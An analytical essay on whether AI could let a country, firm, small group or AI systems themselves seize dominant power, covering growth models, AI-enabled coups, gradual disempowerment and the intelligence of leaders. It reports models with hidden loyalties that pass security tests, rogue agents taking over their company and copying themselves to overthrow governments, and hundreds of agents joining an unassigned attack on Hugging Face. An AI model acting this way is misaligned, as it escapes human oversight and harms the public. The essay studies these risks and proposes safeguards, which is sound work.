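Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead would compound. A leader has to invent each new technology, while followers can study the finished product. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. Limits on trade and self-sufficiency make it harder for the leader to pull away, but copying reverses the feedback by letting the smaller economy grow faster than the larger one.

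The leading country's own companies would do much to spread AI's benefits abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI needs them to make anything physical. An American AI company could therefore earn a great deal by advising, say, German manufacturers on how to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The US government could ban the sales, but American companies would lose the income and perhaps the customers, who could turn to Chinese AI.

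Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had first seized the American government might also outgrow the world, using obedient AI systems to run the state and block trade.

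Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. In his example, the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as normal, while engineers elsewhere reverse-engineer its products at human speed. If they need six months to copy a machine, the leader makes 50 years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, and the copy is obsolete. He added that spying would become harder, because hardly any humans would know the secrets.

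Davidson replied that the followers would use AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. But he had been assuming that both sides had strong AI, while Kokotajlo had been assuming that only one did. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Followers with older AI might then copy too slowly to matter. But software progress would eventually slow and let the followers catch up in AI, so the leader would first have to turn its temporary lead into a majority of the world's useful machines.

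Whether a lead would compound depends mostly on how fast factories and robots can multiply. During a six-month lead, physical capital that doubles every month grows 64-fold, but capital that doubles every year grows only 1.4-fold. Davidson says it is hard to know whether doubling times under three months would arrive soon enough. Kokotajlo expects faster industrial growth and sees a more than 5% chance that superintelligent systems build tiny self-copying machines within three months. With Binder's doubling times of one to two years, a six-month lead would be far too short.

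Suppliers could also refuse to sell to the leader. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy the company, steal its data, hire its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubts that this would work in time, because ASML keeps its secrets in people's heads and on computers without an internet connection, and its factories took many years' worth of its suppliers' output to build.

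Even if copying fails, building the robots in Germany gives the German government some control over them, because it can tax them. Kokotajlo answers that European colonisers also built mines and railways on other people's land. The factories' location would then matter only if the local government could still enforce its laws against their owner.

### Splits in the leading bloc, and resources in space

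If a bloc outgrows everyone else, some of its members could then outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the world's output, then by Davidson's argument 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson finds two of his several answers especially strong. One is that a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold the bloc together. The other is that if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. A commenter questioned whether the government would be strong enough, arguing that governments can resist the rich partly because they depend on the support of a large working population, which would be much poorer relative to the owners of AI.

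A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries can catch up in technology once it approaches its limits, but they can't catch up in resources if the leader has by then taken 90% of the solar system's energy and materials. Davidson leaves open whether the first country into space could take a share of these resources larger than its share of world output. If it couldn't, expanding into space would preserve an existing advantage but not create one.

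Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to use it to build up physical capital before anyone caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion and had nine months left, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson would bet against a company outgrowing the world, although he found it more plausible after a commenter questioned his assumptions. A company would be better than a country at refusing trades that help its rivals, but a government would have strong reasons to stop the company.

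The weakest step in the argument about power may be the one from economic growth to dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. The United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological one, which might eventually let the leader disable its rivals' weapons, though he called this more speculative. His reply implies that outgrowing the rest of the world would not be enough on its own to dominate it.

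### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's formula treats an economy as a single quantity. Sytsma's model, published by RAND in February 2026, separates several things that might keep a leader ahead: the quality of its AI, how widely it uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it on. Differences in these and in other capital produce an income gap between the leader and a follower. In the model, AI can replace workers completely, so a shortage of people never limits production. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead, and feedback between the gaps then determines what happens to the lead.

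Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured in logarithms, so that zero means equality. When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, the gaps change each year by

x′ = a·x + p·z

z′ = q·x + d·z.

If a is negative, a lead in quality fades as the follower copies it. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, and forecasts of a software explosion rely on this feedback. The number p measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, for example by supplying data, and q measures how strongly better AI increases use. Leads in use always fade on their own, so d is negative.

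Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would halve every three and a half years on its own. If p and q are both 0.1, the gaps still close, but at 0.3 they widen, because each adds to the other faster than it shrinks on its own. A lead can therefore compound even if AI never helps to build better AI, provided that p × q exceeds a × d. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the leader's chips and power stations limit how widely it can use its AI. This slows the flywheel, but the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use its AI more, learn from that use and earn still more. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat, because the shortage also keeps the follower out.

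How well this works depends on how much of its income the leader reinvests. Sytsma considers spending from 0.3% of national income a year, roughly what the world spent on cloud computing infrastructure in 2025, to 10%, a wartime effort. If leads in quality and hardware would each fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the model's stability condition for quickly adjusting investment implies that spending 10% lets the lead compound when p is above 0.2. At 0.3%, p would have to exceed 13, and the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. The hardware moat therefore requires spending far above the bottom of the range.

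### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times from wide ranges and followed each case for 20 years. The gap eventually closes in 20–24% of cases, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. In 39–62%, the leader's income becomes at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widens slowly, and the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

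A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a two-year one.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing technology. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two, partly because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware. Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with it took three years.

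These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for a, the strength of the technology's feedback on itself, so they aren't probabilities that such a gap will occur. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive, and the technology self-reinforcing, in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, but kept everything else the same, would get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs instead of half.

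The top of the range is also uncertain. Sytsma starts with estimates of how fast AI software now improves, supposes that automation would quadruple that rate, and counts half of the extra progress as relevant. He assumes that a quarter of this stays with the leader, which gives about 0.5. But this figure measures how fast the leader would pull away, while the model uses it as the rate at which an existing gap multiplies. The two rates are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

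A more basic weakness is the assumption that the feedback stays equally strong for 20 years. If a chip shortage or limits on how much algorithms can improve weaken it after a year or two, the gap may stop growing long before it becomes hundredfold. Sytsma notes that if copying got easier as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader earned five times as much. One response, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and construction of new hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

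| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works when the lead depends on hardware and wider use, because it weakens those links directly. It has much less effect when better AI itself produces better AI. This is partly because Sytsma defines even "strong" denial as lowering a by only 0.06. If a starts at 0.3, the lead still reinforces itself afterwards. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

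Starting denial early helped more than making it stronger. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when it began at the smallest income gaps tested. But the model doesn't cover how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut the leader off from chips. Current American chip export controls work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower.

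Sytsma explicitly does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader coerce others. The model leaves out alliances and third countries, so it does not account for rivals combining against the leader.

### Firms with no limit on size

A country's economy can outgrow the rest of the world's while its output still belongs to thousands of competing firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines when one firm would take over a whole market. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and Legg co-wrote the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

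They separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, output per worker in a firm with m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(c−1).

Here L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The third is the cost of working together. If c is below 1, this cost keeps growing as people spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand over work, and pursue their own aims. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

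1.75/(1 − c) − 1

workers.

| Coordination (c) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. AI that is twice as good at every task doubles a firm's output without making large firms more efficient than small ones. Human teams can also beat an AI system that outperforms the average person. In the example, a programmer who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the whole product. A writer with the opposite scores also has a competence of 1.8, but together they reach 5.

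AI systems might coordinate better than people because copies of one model can pass on everything they are working on and share one objective. If c stays below 1, firms remain limited in size and a growing market has more of them. If c rises above 1, a larger AI firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and almost all output in a very large market comes from firms as large as the market.

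How much this matters depends on how far above 1 coordination gets. At 1.01, a firm that produces 1,000 times as much as another would have only about 7% lower costs per unit. At 1.1, its costs would be about 47% lower. If coordination is only slightly above 1, a small firm with a better product or a loyal customer could survive.

The model is a poor guide to power for a different reason, which is that every firm in it can rent the same AI at the same price. No firm has a technological lead, and the giant firm makes no profit because a newcomer could replace it. Imas and colleagues therefore show that a market can become concentrated even if every rival has equally good AI, but not that the giant's owner could dictate terms. The owner could do that only if something kept newcomers out, such as exclusive control of the chips. They write that in practice, regulation, competition among AI providers,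 limited capacity and supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from growing without limit.

### How well AI agents work together

Imas and colleagues think that current AI is still fairly poor at coordination. In one study they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because agents misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or checked each other's work badly. In another, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Ord's experiments from 2026 suggest that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. One giant firm would be the most efficient only if that power were above 1.

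Some of these results come from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. But in September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents, and the rest to single agents working for longer. OpenAI has found that agents trained in groups easily go back to working independently. Ord's figures probably understate the value of a team, because they leave out the time a team saves.

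The attack on Hugging Face in July is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues list it among the failures, because agents exchanged 70,000 messages when they should have been doing their assigned tasks, and acted on false beliefs about how OpenAI was grading them. It was certainly a failure for the company, but hundreds of agents joined a common effort that nobody had assigned. This suggests that agents that perform poorly on a company's tasks may still cooperate on a large scale on something else.

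The INSEAD working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* gives a reason to expect some of these difficulties to last. It takes an existing classification of failures in 1,642 records of AI teams at work and finds that nearly all of them match problems that every organisation has to solve, whether its members are people or machines. AI teams may solve these problems far better than people do, but shared weights don't solve them by themselves.

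### What would have to be measured

Each model points to a different measurement.

| Model | What to measure | When a lead compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | How long rivals take to copy a technology, and how fast physical capital doubles | The leading bloc has over half of world output, and its capital multiplies faster than rivals can copy |
| Sytsma | How much a lead in quality, use or hardware speeds up the leader's next gain | The feedback is stronger than copying and catch-up investment |
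| Imas and colleagues | How output grows with the number of identical AI copies | Twice as many copies produce more than twice as much |

The third is the easiest to measure today. Imas and colleagues suggest giving each copy of a model a fixed amount of computing power, increasing the number of copies and recording the output, then repeating the test with each new generation of models. They also want statistics on firm size to count rented AI as well as employees, because a company with 50 employees and 10,000 AI agents would otherwise look small. New firms built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar firms.

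Sytsma's feedback is harder to observe because it concerns the gap between two rivals. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't show that a lead compounds, since a rival that sped up equally would stay just as close. Stronger evidence would be a leader pulling further ahead each quarter while its rivals also use AI in their research. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied, so no such lead is visible between them.

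The most useful figures for Davidson's argument would be the doubling time of robots and factories and the time it takes competitors to reproduce a new machine. Both are measurable now, but today's values could mislead, because AI would probably speed up production and copying by different amounts. Waiting until the difference is obvious also carries a risk, because in Sytsma's simulations, weaker measures taken early generally worked better than stronger ones taken after the income gap had widened.

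## Whether a small group could take control without outproducing anyone

A group can take over an existing state in a day, whereas outgrowing the rest of the world takes years even in the faster forecasts, because somebody first has to build the factories. The army, courts and tax office keep working for whoever their members accept as the government, so a group that wins their obedience gets everything the state already owns.

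### Why rulers need other people

Rulers rely on thousands of soldiers and officials to arrest opponents and collect taxes, and each of them can refuse, stall or warn the press. If power rests on authority and trust, as Patel argues, the people who grant these can also withdraw them. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who tried to oust Mikhail Gorbachev commanded much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But they called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey, as the historian Danny Orbach recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

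AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of blocking it. If they decide independently, the chance that the order gets through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If copies of one AI model hold all 100 posts and every copy reacts the same way, the order gets through 95% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so 0.6% is too low, but the difference would still be large.

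The same uniformity could also prevent a coup, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 100 posts. Whether uniformity helps or hinders a coup therefore depends largely on who trains the model and who can change it afterwards.

### AI that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

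A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. This could happen in small steps, each justified by a respectable reason, such as that robots are cheaper than recruits, that AI analysts read faster than human ones, or that a rival country is automating its own army. If the leader then gives an illegal order, there may be very few people left who could refuse to carry it out.

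The leaders of an AI company could instead build a hidden loyalty to themselves into a model. The model would pass the army's security tests, run the army's robots and drones, and serve the company's leaders when they called on it. If AI systems by then do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and few people would need to know about it.

A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into networks. Their advantage would depend on how far their system was ahead of everyone else's. It should help more with hacking than with winning over officers, for the same reasons that intelligence helps more in mathematics than in politics.

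Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies train models not to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. They recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading laboratories more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Several of these safeguards fail if the person who runs them is the plotter. Whoever controls a model's training can train it not to refuse, so outsiders would have to test the model and then confirm that the army is running the version they tested. A rule that AI must obey the law is weakest when the law is in dispute, for instance when a friendly court allows a president to stay on after an election.

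### What each armed unit expects the others to do

Plotters may not have to replace a whole army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied the known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had been through several coup attempts in Ghana. Most said that politics had hardly affected which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, partly for the sake of the soldiers under them.

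Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. According to Australian Outlook, the plotters try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they can more easily make this claim believable.

Suppose 20 armed units are stationed near a capital, and each commander will join a coup only if he expects at least ten other units to join. All 20 will join if their commanders expect the rest to, and none will if they expect the rest to stay loyal. Both outcomes are stable, and a convincing bluff can shift the army from one to the other.

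Now suppose that ten of the units are machines that obey the plotter. Every human commander can count ten units on the plotter's side before deciding, so the other ten join as well. With only five such units, the plotter still has to bluff, but only about five more. The machines sway the commanders only if the commanders know whom the machines obey, so a plotter who has hidden their loyalty has to reveal it first.

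Orbach objects that Singh leaves out legitimacy. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several Japanese leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. For some hours, undecided officers seemed to be starting to side with them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the uprising, and no one with influence could keep supporting it. In Germany in 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the coup collapsed once it was clear that he had survived the attempt to kill him.

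These cases fit a coordination game quite well, because an emperor's order changes what every officer expects the others to do. But they also show that a plotter can't make officers expect whatever the plotter wants. Machines would not defer to an emperor as the officers did unless someone trained them to, so automation would weaken this protection during the seizure of power. Legitimacy would still matter afterwards, because the new rulers would need people to run the hospitals and power stations.

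Crowds can also affect whether a coup succeeds. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan responded through an aide's phone. Angry civilians surrounded the rebels' tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. With AI, plotters could forge messages from every general at once, but the government could do the same, and officers who expected forgeries might wait to see which side the tank crews took. Civilians who surround a tank rely on its crew being unwilling to fire, and an automated tank might fire on them.

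*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) puts much less weight on the size of a group. In its model, a group's influence comes from its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the centre of power, and extra people without these add nothing. If so, a few AI agents that ran the defence ministry's communications could decide a coup, but even a million with no weapons or authority would have little influence on it.

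Capozza also explains why about half of all coups succeed. Plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the success rate reflects how much they stand to win or lose. In a simple version, let success be worth V to them and failure cost them C. An attempt is worthwhile once the chance of success is above

C / (V + C).

If success would be as good for the plotters as failure would be bad (V = C), they act once their chance of success reaches 50%. If AI let them hide their part in a failed attempt, so that failure was only a third as bad for them, they would act at a 25% chance. There would be more coup attempts and a smaller share would succeed, so a falling success rate would not show that states had become safer.

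Many rulers protect themselves by dividing their armed forces, for example by keeping a presidential guard or a militarised police outside the army's command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice, called counterbalancing, using data from many countries and 16 case studies. Hamilton College reports that counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. De Bruin told the college in an interview that it does not deter attempts and can provoke them by causing resentment. It also makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

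This protection depends on soldiers having their own interests to defend, so a government could lose it without reorganising its forces. If the army and the presidential guard both ran on the same model, they might have separate commanders but no independent reason to resist. Buying models from several suppliers would restore some of the division. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of delivering a model that secretly serves the same plotter. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling the whole force. With three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one part is compromised rises to 27%. As with human armies, division makes a complete takeover less likely but fighting between the parts more likely.

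### When AI systems take control for themselves

Human plotters have to recruit one another, and every attempt risks exposure, but copies of one AI model might already share aims. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. He said that about ten minds would then decide almost everything, and that nobody yet knows how to choose their values.

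In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and has just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave the most prominent recent warning of this kind. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the American military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

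A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and was significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that one built without such precautions would do so well over 30% of the time. The figures are one expert's judgement, and no experiment or past case could confirm them closely, but he has worked on the problem for many years. He is saying that the risk is much too high to accept, not that a takeover will happen in the next year.

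*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano fears. A group of rogue agents gains effective control of the company that built them and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the American government.

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined without instructions from anyone, is much stronger evidence for the beginning of this story than for its end. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes such incidents seriously but doubts that they lead towards rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. Steckler quotes Cotra's version of the story, in which governments and armies "may fully depend on these systems" by the time the agents control their company. If armies do depend on them, the agents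 could seize weapons from the inside. If armies keep their weapons under separate human control, the agents would have to deceive, bribe or threaten many people, or build weapons of their own.

Hardware also limits how many copies can run at once. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that the world had the equivalent of 12 to 17 million Nvidia H100 chips for AI at the end of 2025. To run one billion copies at once on that stock, each chip would have to run 60 to 85. The stock has grown considerably since, and models may come to need less computing power, but billions of copies would probably need most of the world's AI data centres. Other companies own these, and people can cut off their electricity. It would be much easier to find hardware for a few million copies, and that many might be enough to take control.

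Christiano also worries that if a laboratory discovered its new system was dangerous and delayed using it, another state could steal the system and carry on. Kokotajlo says security staff at the major laboratories have told him that Chinese intelligence has probably already got in. Leaks make it harder for one owner to dominate because they spread know-how among rivals, but they would also make it harder for anybody to hold back a dangerous system.

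### Losing bargaining power without a coup

People could also lose control gradually, without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

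The process can reinforce itself. Firms replace their staff with AI because their competitors have done so. The government then gets less of its tax revenue from wages and more from the profits of AI companies, so ministers have more reason to listen to those companies. If voters ask for rules to slow the change, the government has a reason to refuse. If it has also automated its police, it has less to fear from protests.

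Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call a similar process *The Intelligence Curse*, by analogy with the "resource curse" of some oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's schools and health because it doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that live on AI revenue to be tempted to do the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats human takeover separately from AI takeover, but the two are hard to tell apart on the slow route, because a small group of owners, the AI systems or nobody in particular might end up in charge.

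If workers produce 60% of what a state can tax, a general strike would be ruinous and the government would have to negotiate. If they produce 5%, the government can wait until the strikers run out of money. Economic models with bottlenecks suggest that this change could come late and suddenly, because a few essential tasks might still require people. Until machines could do those tasks too, the people who did them would have more leverage than ever, but everyone else would already have lost theirs.

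Davidson uses history to support this link between usefulness and political power. In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, he argues that democracies came to dominate partly because industrial nations needed educated citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and that AI would reverse this trend. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also needed engineers and skilled workers. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can act together, and dictatorships work hard to prevent that.

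Some people also keep political power without producing much. Pensioners, for example, still vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on most citizens' work. But Norway's government relies on Norwegians to staff its army and courts, and pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. We can't infer much from either case about a state that needed almost nobody's help.

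The slow pace at least leaves time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the intelligence explosion, because afterwards whoever is ahead would have little reason to sign.

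### Rival laboratories and the government

The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally capable, so a group plotting to take control with one would face opponents using the other. Those opponents could use their model to audit military software for hidden loyalties or help a parliament plan its defence, but only if they had access to the relevant systems. Citizens with capable chatbots would still be at a disadvantage against police robots running on a model that someone else controlled.

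A government can also restrain a laboratory before it becomes dangerous. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Routes through the leader of an AI company account for only about eight percentage points, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. National leaders play a part in most of the estimated risk. In the two likeliest scenarios, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a top AI company.

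A dispute over encryption, which keeps bank payments and private messages secret, gives some idea of how much governments can currently restrain AI laboratories. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

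The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. This account comes from a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

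In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports of its request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

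This evidence suggests that the government has real influence over the laboratories, but the episode did not test whether it could force them to stop, because it only made a request and the companies publicly agreed with most of its aims. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would be firmer control if accurate. In both cases, the companies cooperated. The NSA learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them, but a company leader planning to seize power would keep quiet.

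The request would also create something close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, because a small team overseen by an intelligence agency would know how to read other people's messages. There may be no better way to handle such a discovery, since publishing it would help thieves and hostile states. But the more firmly a government can control the laboratories, the more a head of government could do with their AI. Protection against misuse then depends on courts, a legislature and officials who can still refuse improper orders.

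### What each route physically needs

Since none of these routes requires a leader to outproduce the world, the limits on factories and energy affect them very differently.

| Route | Physical resources it still needs | Who could withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| Coup with obedient machines | Armed machines near the seat of government, the computers that run them, fuel and communications | Other armed units, and the people who maintain and supply the machines |
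| Takeover by AI systems | Data centres and electricity, and weapons or people who will act for them | Data-centre owners, grid operators and armed forces |
| Gradual loss of bargaining power | Enough robots, chips and energy to replace most workers and soldiers | Workers in tasks that machines can't yet do, and voters while their votes still count |

The gradual route, in which machines replace workers, needs by far the most robots and power stations. Even under the higher estimates of humanoid robot production in 2030, a year's output would replace only a small share of the people who do physical work. Shortages of both would probably leave many people with some leverage for years after AI had mastered office work.

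A coup needs very little by comparison. In 1936, rebels occupied much of central Tokyo with little more than a thousand soldiers, and the world now makes many more humanoid robots than that each year. Those robots can't yet do a soldier's job, and a modern capital has better defences. But once armed machines work well enough, a factory could make enough for a coup long before the country had enough to replace its workforce. If the government had bought the machines for its army, the plotters wouldn't need to pay for them.

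## What expertise has done for individuals and small groups

Patel suspected that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with skill at abstract thought. Swedish data can partly test this. For decades, nearly every Swedish man took the same intelligence test at about 18, when he reported for military service, and researchers have since matched the scores with the men's later careers.

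### How intelligent are people in powerful jobs?

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used records of 1.3 million of these men, 26,000 of whom served as chief executives. The army also measured the men's height, and its psychologists interviewed them to assess traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The interview score was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by intelligence and then height. This counts against Patel's guess, although running a company is a much milder form of power than he had in mind.

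The median head of a large company scored in the top 17% for intelligence, and in the top 5% for the three traits combined. More than 100 times as many other managers had a better combination of traits but didn't get such a job during the seven-year study. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient.

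Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors averaged about 110 on an IQ scale and members of parliament about 113. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also scored well above their brothers. Doctors scored highest of the professions compared. Academic social scientists also outscored the mayors, but had some of the lowest leadership scores.

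Studies disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average ability among 59,000 Swedish men rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about IQ 115. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found that in Finland and Norway, ability rose fastest among the highest earners.

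Even the Swedish plateau doesn't show that high ability stops helping. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the plateau with a model in which luck matters and early success makes later success easier. Suppose 16,000 fairly able people each have a 1% chance of a top job, and 100 exceptional people each have a 10% chance. About 160 fairly able people and ten exceptional ones will get top jobs, so the typical holder of a top job is only fairly able, even though exceptional ability makes success ten times as likely.

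It remains unclear why such similar countries differ. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedish study included men earlier in their careers, before high ability had raised their earnings. But Oikofuge describes the Swedish earnings as averages from around the age of 40, so this may not be the reason.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested whether people think less of leaders much more intelligent than themselves. They collected ratings of 379 middle managers, mostly at multinational companies, from 2,905 of the managers' subordinates, peers and bosses. For the 171 managers with complete data, ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

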